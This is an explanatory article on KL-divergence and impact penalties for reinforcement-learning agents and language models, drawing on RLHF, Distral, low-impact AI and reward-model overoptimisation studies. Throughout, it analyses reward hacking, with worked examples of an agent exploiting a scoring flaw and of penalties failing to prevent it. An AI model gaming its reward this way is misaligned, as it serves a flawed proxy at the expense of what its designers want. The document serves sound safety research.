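# Penalising divergence from a default policy: KL-regularised and impact-based objectives for reinforcement-learning agents

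## What it means to penalise an agent for departing from a default

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by reward. At each step, the agent is in some situation (the state) and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the average total reward as high as possible. The agent may be a simulated robot choosing joint movements or a language model choosing the next word.

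The reward that designers give an agent is nearly always a proxy for what they want. The true reward is the score they would give if they could inspect every outcome and had thought everything through. The proxy reward and the true reward tend to agree over ordinary behaviour but differ at the extremes, and a strong optimiser pushes behaviour to the extremes. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that shutting down the internet satisfies the goal "filter spam", and that killing the patient, which also kills the tumour, satisfies "cure this person's cancer". A weak agent given either goal does roughly the sensible thing, because it can do little else. Learned rewards can also be exploited. A reward model is a program trained to predict which of two texts a person prefers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed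 as Bayesian inference*, note that it only approximates those preferences, and that a language model optimised against it can exploit its errors. Raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward is called reward hacking.

Designers can keep repairing a flawed reward, or they can accept that it will stay flawed and penalise the agent for departing from a default known to be tolerable. The default can be a policy, in which case the penalty applies to actions that are unusual under that policy, or a state of the world, in which case it applies to changes to that state.

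### Measuring departure from a policy

Write π0 for the default policy, the one from which departures cost the agent something. It might be an imitation of careful people, an earlier version of the agent, or a rule that picks actions at random. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In a given state it is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / π0(a)],

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is an average over what the agent itself does: for each action, take the ratio of the agent's probability to the default's, take the natural logarithm, and weight the result by how often the agent acts that way. The unit is the nat. An agent that always takes an action the default takes half the time pays ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the default takes that action once in a thousand times, the figure is ln 1000, about 6.9.

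The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that it lacks the formal properties of a distance, although practitioners often call it one. Swapping the two policies changes its value. KL(π‖π0) averages over the agent's actions, so it penalises actions the default would hardly ever take. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that, for language models, this direction does not penalise a policy for abandoning valid behaviour that the default would have produced, and that the policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty so long as the default already contained them. KL(π0‖π) averages over the default's actions, so it penalises the agent for abandoning them.

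### The objective and its best policy

The penalised objective subtracts the divergence from the reward:

J(π) = E[reward] − β · KL(π‖π0).

The penalty weight β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. The formula predates its now well-known use in language-model training; *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) cites uses going back to 2007.

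For a single choice the best policy has an exact form, and the derivation is short. Write the objective as one sum, Σ π(a) · {r(a) − β ln[π(a)/π0(a)]}. Since r(a) equals β ln exp(r(a)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / (π0(a) · exp(r(a)/β))].

This is nearly a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not add up to one. Let Z be their total, Z = Σ π0(a) · exp(r(a)/β), and divide by it to get a proper policy, π*(a) = π0(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z. Then

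J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. So the unique best policy is

π*(a) ∝ π0(a) · exp(reward(a)/β).

Lambert derives the formula by the same steps, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it using a Lagrange multiplier. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior and the reward as evidence. In a multi-step task, the same form holds at each state if the best penalised return obtainable after an action replaces its immediate reward.

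The optimal policy multiplies each of the default's action probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. A large β makes these factors nearly equal, so the agent stays close to the default. As β falls towards zero, the agent almost always chooses the highest-reward action that the default ever takes.

### Three plans and a scoring flaw

Suppose an agent can leave a task undone, do it properly, or exploit a flaw in the scoring. The default policy chooses these plans with probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, respectively. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 10, and the designers' true scores would be 0, 1 and −1. Given the default probabilities and proxy rewards, the formula gives the best policy at each penalty weight.

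| β | Undone | Done properly | Exploited | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default policy | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 74.2% | 13.6% | 12.2% | 1.36 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 95.0% | 9.51 | −0.94 | 6.36 |

At β = 5 the penalty keeps exploitation rare and the true reward rises slightly, but the agent has barely improved on the default. At β = 2 the proxy reward is about twelve times its starting value and the true reward has fallen almost to zero. At β = 1 the agent exploits the flaw nearly every time.

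No intermediate value of the penalty weight β solves the problem, because β controls how far the agent moves from the default while the proxy reward still determines the direction. The chance of proper work peaks at about 13.7%, near β = 2.2, where the chance of exploitation is already 8.6%. The odds of exploitation against proper work are 0.01 · exp(9/β). They are 1 to 100 under the default, rise steadily as β falls, and pass 1 to 1 just below β = 2.

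Reward enters the objective linearly, but rarity enters only as a logarithm. Exploiting the flaw with certainty incurs a penalty of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 1 that leaves a net score of 10 − 6.9 = 3.1, compared with 0.11 for following the default. Doing the task properly with certainty incurs a penalty of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and nets −1.3. Always exploiting the flaw therefore scores higher than following the default, which in turn scores higher than always doing the task properly. If the default had used the exploit once in a million times, the penalty would have been 13.8 nats and the agent at β = 1 would have used it only about 2% of the time. But raising the proxy reward from 10 to 17 would cancel that improvement.

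Reversing the divergence makes matters worse here. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the best policy when the penalty is β · KL(π0‖π). It gives each plan its default probability times β/(c − reward), where the constant c is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. With the same three plans, exploitation then takes about 50% at β = 5, 80% at β = 2 and 90% at β = 1. The 50% policy still leaves the task undone 45% of the time, which is half as often as the default does. KL(π0‖π) averages over the default's behaviour, where leaving the task undone is most common, so it comes to only 0.68 nats. KL(π‖π0) averages over the agent's behaviour, half of which is something the default does once in a thousand times, so it comes to 2.73 nats. The second number is the relevant one for a designer worried about rare and harmful actions, which is why the agent's policy should come first in the divergence.

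If the default gives an action probability zero, no reward can make the agent take it, because zero times any exponential is still zero. The reversed divergence gives no such guarantee, since an action with π0(a) = 0 adds nothing to its sum. The guarantee is hard to obtain in practice, because neural-network policies usually give every available action some probability. It can also do harm, since a default that wrongly rules out a good action rules it out for the agent too. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines a continuous version of this problem, in which the default is a bell curve over actions, learned from demonstrations. As the curve's width shrinks towards zero, the divergence goes to infinity. Training became slow and unstable and produced poor policies, and setting a minimum width did not fix this.

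### From one choice to a whole trajectory

Agents usually act many times, so the penalty has to cover a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions. Following the notation of Galashov and colleagues, let x_t be the history up to step t. The probability of a trajectory is a product of factors: the chance of the starting state, then for each step the policy's probability π(a_t | x_t) and the environment's probability of moving to the next state. The same starting conditions and the same environment apply under the default. When one divides the agent's probability for a trajectory by the default's, those factors therefore cancel, as *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows for trajectories of finite length, and only the policies' factors remain. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the agent's own trajectories gives

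KL(whole trajectory) = E[Σ_t KL(π(·|x_t) ‖ π0(·|x_t))].

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a line-by-line proof of the same identity for generated text, where each word or word fragment (a token) is an action. Galashov and colleagues penalise the divergence at every step and discount later steps, so their objective matches the whole-trajectory divergence exactly only without discounting.

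The expectation is taken over the histories the agent produces. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, stress that the direction of the divergence also determines this. If the direction is reversed, the average is taken over histories the default would produce. The agent could then act in any way without penalty in situations the default never reaches.

Summing the penalty over steps has an awkward consequence for long tasks, because many small departures can outweigh a single extreme one. An agent that copies the default at every step except one, where it takes an action with probability 1/1000 under the default, incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats for the episode. A diligent agent might instead take, at each of a hundred steps, a careful action that the default takes half the time. Its penalty is 100 · ln 2, or 69 nats, which is ten times as much. The penalty adds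 up how improbable the behaviour is under the default, regardless of how much that behaviour matters.

Training code does not always follow the gradient of this sum. *EMA Policy Gradient* distinguishes two versions of the gradient. The gradient of the whole-sequence divergence weights each token by its own log ratio plus those of all later tokens. The per-step version, which holds the history fixed, weights each token by its own log ratio alone, so it does not discourage a step that is ordinary in itself but leads to sharp divergence later.

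### Penalising change to the world instead

The other family leaves the agent's choice of actions alone and looks at the results. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote down its general form:

U = u − μR.

Here u is the agent's active goal, R measures how much the agent changes the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty, as β did above (later papers often write λ). They compare the world with the AI on to the world in which nobody ever successfully turned it on. To give that second world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal crossing an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. One of their candidates for R describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference between the probability of any combination of values with the AI on and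 the probability of that same combination with it off.

KL divergence does not work as a measure of R because, as with the impossible actions discussed earlier, it is infinite. Any world with the AI on has zero probability given that the AI is off, and vice versa.

Armstrong and Levinstein bound u above, and they want values near the bound to be fairly easy to reach. If u were unbounded, an agent could find a gain in u large enough to outweigh an enormous penalty. They also say that R is unbounded, but the candidate just described is bounded, because the difference between two probabilities is at most 1 and so the total penalty is at most μ. With that R, safety depends on μ being large compared with the range of u.

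The ceiling would also help the KL penalty. In the three-plan example, capping the proxy reward at 1 means exploitation scores no better than proper work, and the chance of exploitation at β = 1 drops from 95% to 0.2%. With the cap, lowering β further raises the chance of proper work to about 99%, and the chance of exploitation never exceeds 1%. However, the designers must know in advance roughly what score proper work earns.

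Choosing μ is itself hazardous. The obvious procedure is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and then act dangerously after the next, with no useful range in between. The table above shows a milder version of this jump, with exploitation rising from 12% to 95% as β falls from 2 to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein consider another problem more basic. People may notice and discuss the fact that the AI did anything at all, which could affect later policy and research, so there may be no μ at which the AI is both useful and low-impact.

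### A default policy is not a baseline

An impact penalty compares the state of the world with a baseline, which is easy to confuse with a default policy. A default policy is a rule for acting, and penalising departures from it requires only the probability of each action under the agent's policy and under the default, with no information about consequences. A baseline is a state of affairs, such as the world as it stood at the start or as it would be had the agent done nothing. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, and relative reachability depends on it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list what an impact penalty needs: a default world for comparison, a measure of impact, and a model that predicts what an action will do.

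The two penalties can disagree completely. Suppose a maintenance robot's default policy opens a certain valve every morning, and today a pipe downstream is broken. Opening the valve floods the building but incurs no KL penalty, because the default policy would do the same. Now suppose that on a normal day the robot taps the valve three times before opening it. The KL penalty is large because the default policy almost never does this, even though the taps don't change the outcome.

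"Doing nothing" shows the difference between a baseline and a default policy most clearly, because it can serve as either. It works well enough as a baseline, where the penalty grows with the gap between the actual world and the world in which the agent stayed idle. But a default policy that always picks inaction gives every other action probability zero, so the KL penalty on doing anything else is infinite and the agent never acts.

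## Uninformed and learned default policies in games and robotics

A usable default policy has to give some probability to everything the agent might need to do, and the simplest one gives every action equal probability. Researchers in games and robotics used this uninformed policy for years, then began to learn the default from behaviour. They wanted agents to learn faster, not to protect against a flawed reward. Their results are still relevant to safety because they show what a KL penalty encourages under each kind of default.

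### The uniform default and the entropy bonus

With n actions, the uniform default has π0(a) = 1/n, and the divergence becomes

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(a) · ln π(a) + ln n = ln n − H(π).

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and ln n for one that picks uniformly. The penalised objective is therefore

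J(π) = E[reward] + β · H(π) − β · ln n.

The last term is the same for every policy, so penalising departures from a uniform default amounts to rewarding the agent for acting randomly. Galashov and colleagues list the usual reasons for doing this: it stops the policy from settling on one action too early, encourages it to learn several solutions to a task, and makes it more robust to disturbances.

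The bonus also changes which states the agent prefers. For a single choice, the derivation of the best policy gave the highest achievable score as β · ln Z. In a multi-step task, let Q(a) be the best penalised return obtainable after action a. With a uniform default, the value of a state is then

V = β · ln[(1/n) · Σ exp(Q(a)/β)].

This is the soft value, which lies between the average of the Q(a) and their maximum. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* derives the version for an arbitrary default policy, whose probabilities replace 1/n.

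If a state has four actions, each of which earns 1 or 0 and ends the episode, the state's soft value depends on how many of them earn a reward of 1.

| β | One good action | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

An ordinary reward-maximiser would value all these states at 1, since it can always pick a good action. The penalised agent values them less because choosing a good action more often than the default does incurs a penalty. At β = 0.5 with one good action, its best policy takes that action 71% of the time. This diverges from the default by 0.47 nats, giving a penalty of 0.23 and a state value of 0.71 − 0.23 = 0.48. If the agent must get two such choices right in a row, the value of the starting state falls to 0.17. Agents trained this way therefore favour states where random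 mistakes do less harm, a preference that also bears on whether mildly optimising agents seek power.

### A vase on the shortest route

The preference is cautious in a sense, but it protects only what the reward already measures. In an invented example, a robot can move in four directions and earns a fixed reward for reaching a door. The straight route takes three moves and knocks over a vase, while a route around the vase takes five. The reward does not depend on the vase or on the time taken.

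A robot following a fixed route takes each action with probability 1, while the uniform default takes it with probability 1/4, so each move adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of KL divergence. The total is 3 · ln 4 ≈ 4.2 nats for the three-move route through the vase and 5 · ln 4 ≈ 6.9 nats for the five-move route around it. The robot would have no reason to prefer either route without the penalty, so adding it makes breaking the vase the better choice.

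Adjusting β doesn't make the agent favour the route that avoids the vase. When moves have deterministic effects, the formula for the best policy applies to whole routes. The two routes earn the same reward, so the reward factor cancels and the odds depend only on their default probabilities, 1/64 for the route through the vase and 1/1024 for the other. The agent therefore favours the route through the vase by 16 to 1 for any β. To make the odds even, the designers would have to deduct β · ln 16, about 2.8β, from the reward when the vase breaks, so strengthening the KL penalty, which was meant as a safeguard, requires a larger deduction.

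The soft value doesn't discourage breaking the vase either, because the robot still has the same four moves and the same prospects of reward afterwards. A random walk is more likely to follow a particular short route than a particular long one, so the KL penalty biases the robot toward short routes. An impact penalty could directly penalise breaking the vase.

This example also shows that the penalty and the entropy bonus are equivalent only if the agent cannot change the length of the episode. The term β · ln n is added at every step, so its total depends on that length. If every episode has five steps, a robot that reaches the door in three can spend the last two moving at random, and the gap between the routes is 2 · ln 4 under either objective. If the episode ends at the door, the gap differs between the objectives. The KL penalty subtracts from the return for each extra deliberate step,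 whereas the entropy bonus adds nothing for a deliberate step and adds to the return for each extra random one.

### Todorov and the system left to itself

One early use of the KL penalty had nothing to do with randomness for its own sake. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), wanted to make control problems easier to compute. His default is a rule about the world and not about actions. It consists of the passive dynamics, written p, which give the probability of each next state when nobody controls the system. The controller sets its own next-state probabilities, u, and each step has the cost

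q(x) + KL(u‖p),

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x. Todorov presented the divergence as a measure of how "large" an action is.

Substituting z = exp(V/β), where V is the soft value of a state, removes the logarithm and makes the planning equations linear. Each state's z is the average of z over the next states under the default policy, multiplied by a factor for the immediate reward. Standard numerical software can solve these linear equations, whereas the equations in ordinary planning are nonlinear because they take a maximum over actions in every state.

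Passive dynamics resemble the inaction baseline of an impact penalty, since both describe what would happen if the agent did nothing, but the resemblance is limited. Todorov (2014) states in lecture slides that the controller may never produce a transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics. The method therefore needs a system that moves at random when left alone. If an unpowered robot arm hung perfectly still, no controller could lift it. The divergence also depends only on how likely each next state was, so it penalises a permanent change no more than a temporary one of equal probability.

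### Distral and the default learned from the agent

A uniform default contains no knowledge of how to act. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a default learned across several tasks. The method trains a separate policy for each task and a shared policy, π0, that serves as the default for all of them. Each task policy maximises its own reward minus the KL penalty, and π0 is repeatedly refitted to the task policies' behaviour, which passes useful behaviour from one task to the others.

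Refitting the default to minimise the average KL(π‖π0) over the task policies makes it a mixture of those policies. At each state, it gives an action the average probability that the task policies give it, weighted by how often each task leads to that state. This is because the only part of the average KL that depends on the default is −Σ (average π(a)) · ln π0(a), which is smallest when π0 equals the average policy.

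With only one task the mixture is a copy of the agent, the divergence is zero and the penalty vanishes. Teh and colleagues therefore added a separate entropy bonus. If η is its weight, the best policy for a task becomes

π(a) ∝ π0(a)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(Q(a)/(β+η)).

The experiments that combined the two terms weighted them equally, so the default policy's probabilities entered as their square roots. An action that the default takes one time in a million is then treated as if it were taken one time in a thousand. This helps exploration but weakens any protection that came from the action being rare under the default.

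The simplest experiment used two rooms joined by a corridor, with a different goal position for each task. The shared policy learned to keep going in the same direction along the corridor, and the agent learned much faster than agents trained on each task alone. Teh and colleagues then tested Distral in first-person 3D environments. On eight mazes, it learned faster and reached higher final scores than three versions of A3C, a standard algorithm. Versions of Distral without the entropy bonus learned quickly at first but finished lower, probably because they stopped exploring too soon. On eight laser-tag levels, which differed much more from one another, Distral clearly beat A3C trained on all the levels together, but was not significantly better than A3C trained separately on each. This suggests that a shared default helps most when the tasks call for similar behaviour.

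A default of this kind is a poor safeguard because it follows the agent. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) describes it as "more or less the union of the task policies", which expands during training to cover whatever those policies do. At β = 1, the earlier agent exploited a scoring flaw 95% of the time. Under the original default, the penalty for exploiting the flaw with certainty was 6.9 nats. Refitting the default to this agent reduces that penalty to ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats. The penalty can slow the spread of a bad habit, but it is almost zero once the habit is common. This is not an objection to using Distral to share knowledge, which is still how *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the role of the KL term in such methods.

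### Hiding the goal from the default

Galashov and colleagues found that withholding information from the default also stops it from becoming a copy of the agent, even within a single task. A walking robot's policy might receive the robot's joint positions and the target's location, while the default receives only the joint positions. The default then has to learn the agent's average behaviour across all situations with the same joint positions.

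Suppose the robot comes to a junction and turns left for half of its goals and right for the other half. A default that doesn't receive the goal can do no better than give each direction a probability of 1/2, so the divergence at each turn is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. This equals one bit, the amount of information the turn reveals about the goal. In the corridor before the junction, the robot walks forward whatever its goal, so the default can predict its actions and the divergence is zero. Galashov and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected divergence is an upper bound on the information that actions carry about whatever the default cannot observe. The penalty thus discourages the agent from letting this hidden information affect its behaviour more than the reward justifies.

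Their measurements of a four-legged walker fit this account. The divergence was low while the walker moved between targets and rose sharply near each one, where it had to stop and turn. These peaks reflect responses to the goal and are unrelated to danger. If the default received no information about people nearby, a swerve to avoid someone would incur the same kind of penalty.

The learned default sped up learning considerably for complicated bodies, such as the four-legged walker and a humanoid with 21 actuators, on tasks that rewarded the robot only for achieving a goal. It made little or no difference when the reward guided the robot continuously or the body was simple. A default that received all of the policy's inputs was less useful than one that received only some of them.

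The same paper tested the uniform default in a set of 3D game environments. Earlier agents had used a small set of actions that people had chosen by hand, with more ways to move forward than back. Galashov and colleagues instead used 648 combinations of basic actions, and the agent did poorly with a uniform default over all of them. A single learned distribution, the same in every state, did surprisingly well. It gave forward movement a probability of about 70% and backward movement about 10%. Learning the default brought no gain with the hand-picked actions. The uniform default had worked earlier because people had already put their knowledge into the list of actions, which determines what behaviour a uniform default favours.

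A change to the objective can affect safety without significantly affecting learning. In a further test, reversing the divergence made no significant difference to how the walker learned to reach its targets, but in the three-plan example the same reversal greatly increased the exploitation of a scoring flaw.

### Behaviour priors and what counts as normal

In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) examined what such defaults learn. In one task, a four-legged robot had to push a box to one location and then walk to another. It earned a reward of 10 for either part and a bonus of 50 for completing both. Most policies got stuck doing only the walking. The researchers trained several defaults with different inputs, then ran each on its own to see how it behaved.

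A default that received only information about the robot's body wandered about. When it also received the positions of the targets, it walked towards them. When it received the position of the box instead, it pushed the box around, and the agent trained against this default learned fastest. Tirumala and colleagues add that the default that walked to the targets might work better in a new task where touching the box brought a negative reward. This matters for safety because a default learned where pushing objects is rewarded puts only a small penalty on pushing them, even in a room where the object is fragile. The uniform default favours breaking the vase because the route is short, while a default of this kind could favour it because contact with objects was normal in the tasks it was learned from.

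The mathematical form of the default matters as well as its inputs. Tirumala and colleagues imagine an agent that must go left (−1) or right (+1) depending on a light that the default cannot observe. A default in the form of a single bell curve has to cover both directions, so its centre falls at their average, 0, which is never a good choice and was never performed. If the two directions are equally common, the fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 1 and gives 0 about 1.6 times the probability density of either correct action. The penalty then pulls the agent towards 0.

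Memory also helped when a task required visiting four targets in a particular order. A default that remembered past steps had learned which sequences were likely, and it sped up learning more than a default without memory. Tirumala and colleagues conclude that a default has to be narrow enough to guide the agent and broad enough to include the solution to its next task. They consider a uniform default over trajectories of limited use because it captures nothing about the task.

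### Defaults that are too sure of themselves

A default can also be learned from demonstrations. This would seem safer than learning it from the agent's own behaviour, since the default stays fixed during training, but it can be unreliable in situations that the demonstrators never encountered. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, by Rudner, Lu and colleagues, traced unstable training to bell-curve defaults with very small widths. The narrow widths arise from the standard fitting method, in which a neural network outputs the centre and width of the curve for each state and is trained to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. This training does not reward a wide curve where there are no data. The width shrank towards zero away from the demonstrations, so the default was most confident where it had the least data.

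The effect on the penalty follows from the formula for two bell curves. If the agent's curve and the default's have the same variance σ0², and their centres are μ and μ0, then

KL = (μ − μ0)² / (2σ0²).

If the centres are 0.5 apart, the divergence is 12.5 nats with a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats with a variance of 0.001. The training signal grows in the same way, because the gradient contains the term (a − μ0)/σ0², which rises from 50 to 500 for an action 0.5 away from the default's centre. This pushes the agent strongly towards the default's guess, which may be poor.

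Rudner and colleagues tested the effect of the default's variance separately from the quality of its actions. On simulated walking tasks, they fixed the centres at values that achieved 60% of the best possible performance, then set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the divergence and the gradients exploded, and the agent's returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

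The other ablation used a simulated robot hand that had to unlatch and open a door. The defaults all had the same centres, which were good enough to open the door about 80% of the time, and differed only in how their widths were estimated. With widths from neural networks, including methods meant to measure uncertainty, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time, far less often than the default itself, and eventually got worse. With widths from a Gaussian process, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time. A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new state with the recorded ones, and it becomes less certain as they become less similar. The neural-network widths had a floor, a variance of about 0.01, which limits how strongly the penalty can push the agent towards the default but doesn't make the default less certain in unfamiliar states.

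The remedy is practical, though it can slow training. On one walking task, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen. With all fifteen, each round of training took 47 seconds, compared with 12 for a neural-network default.

A default policy that widens away from the data keeps the agent close to the experts in states they visited and lets it explore freely elsewhere. This helps learning but weakens the default as a safeguard, because a proxy reward is least likely to be reliable in unfamiliar states. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* that KL-regularised objectives give limited safety guarantees during training. Their alternative combines the learned policy with a hand-written robot controller whenever the robot acts, and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain, so the controller dominates in unfamiliar states. This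 method is only as safe as the controller, which they assume to be risk-averse.

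## The KL penalty in language-model training

Developers of language models already have a default policy worth staying close to, whereas robotics researchers had to construct one. A model trained to predict human text makes sensible sentences far more probable than nonsense. Further training with a reward starts from that model, and the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to it.

### From human comparisons to a penalised reward

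Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described a procedure now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their main model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and a frozen copy served as the default policy. In one task, the model had to continue passages from books in a positive tone. It wrote four continuations of each, and a paid labeller picked the best.

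These choices trained a reward model, which gives each continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). The training assumes that a labeller picks continuation i with probability exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j), where the sum runs over the four, and adjusts the scores to make the choices that labellers really made as probable as possible. The language model then learns by reinforcement, with the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)].

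The subtracted term, averaged over the texts the trained model writes, is β times the KL divergence. The log ratio for a text is a sum with one term per token, just as the log ratio for a trajectory has one term per step. In Lambert's code, the trained model writes a text, both models compute the probability of every token in it, and the program subtracts the default model's log probabilities from the trained model's. The sum for a single text can be negative if the default model gives the text a higher probability than the trained model does, but its expected value over the trained model's texts cannot be.

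Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the model's texts within the range where the reward model was accurate. In the tone task, the penalty was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed a target divergence for some experiments and adjusted β during training to reach it. At each update, their controller computes the relative error, e = (KL − target)/target, clips it to [−0.2, 0.2], and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e. A divergence 10% above the target raises β by 1%. No update can change β by more than 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

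The controller replaces a fixed penalty per nat with a target for the total divergence. One set of runs used a target of 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, which is enough for a model to always write a kind of text that the default writes once in 3,000 attempts. In the earlier three-plan example, always exploiting the scoring flaw produces a divergence of only 6.9 nats. No policy in that example reaches 8 nats, so a controller with that target would keep lowering β, and the agent would end up exploiting the flaw every time.

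The penalty also cannot correct errors in the labels. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons for a summarisation task mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, perhaps because checking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy. On one summarisation dataset, the researchers and the labellers picked the same best summary 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

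### The posterior and the collapse without it

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum of this procedure as a Bayesian posterior, and training towards it as the standard technique of variational inference. The weight β sets how heavily the reward counts as evidence. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 squares the factor exp(reward/β), which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice. This interpretation also reveals a weakness, which is that the Bayesian update treats the reward as correct evidence, so an error in the reward model affects the posterior as if it were a fact about what people want.

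Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it among several if they tie. A model repeatedly asked for a poem would write the same one each time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking, because it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Collapse does less harm where each question has one best answer, but even there it removes the measure of uncertainty that a full distribution over answers provides.

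The Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from choosing how to reach it. If a chatbot must never use a curse word, the target is the default with every text that contains a curse removed and the other probabilities rescaled. If 1% of the default's texts contain a curse, the target's KL divergence from the default is only 0.01 nats. A filter that discards those texts and samples again draws from the target exactly, without reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues conclude that KL-regularised training succeeds because of the divergence, since reward maximisation without it degenerates while other ways of minimising a divergence work well. They concede that their account doesn't explain why reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

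### How far a proxy can be trusted

That square root is central to the best-known measurements of overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human labellers. They defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of texts. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

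They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score; its divergence from the default is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for √KL, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (A − B · ln d),

where the constants A and B differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By the fitted formulas, best-of-n loses all its gains once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning loses them at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula is less secure near zero, where its slope is infinite.

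Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data delayed or softened the decline. A larger policy did not make it start earlier, since the gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a policy a fifth of its size. Of the two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning moved much further from the default policy to reach the same scores, so a given KL divergence does not correspond to a fixed amount of optimisation.

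Gao and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty helps. A heavier penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

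*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the earlier reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit, although the paper measured quality by GPT-4's verdict on the answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for the square root. Suppose the true scores of the default's texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy at divergence K can gain at most

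K/t + t·σ²/2

in average true score. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this bound as tight as possible, and it becomes σ · √(2K). At 8 nats that is four standard deviations. The same argument with the sign of the score reversed limits the loss to the same amount, so under this assumption a KL budget also caps the damage. The argument depends on the thin tails of the bell curve.

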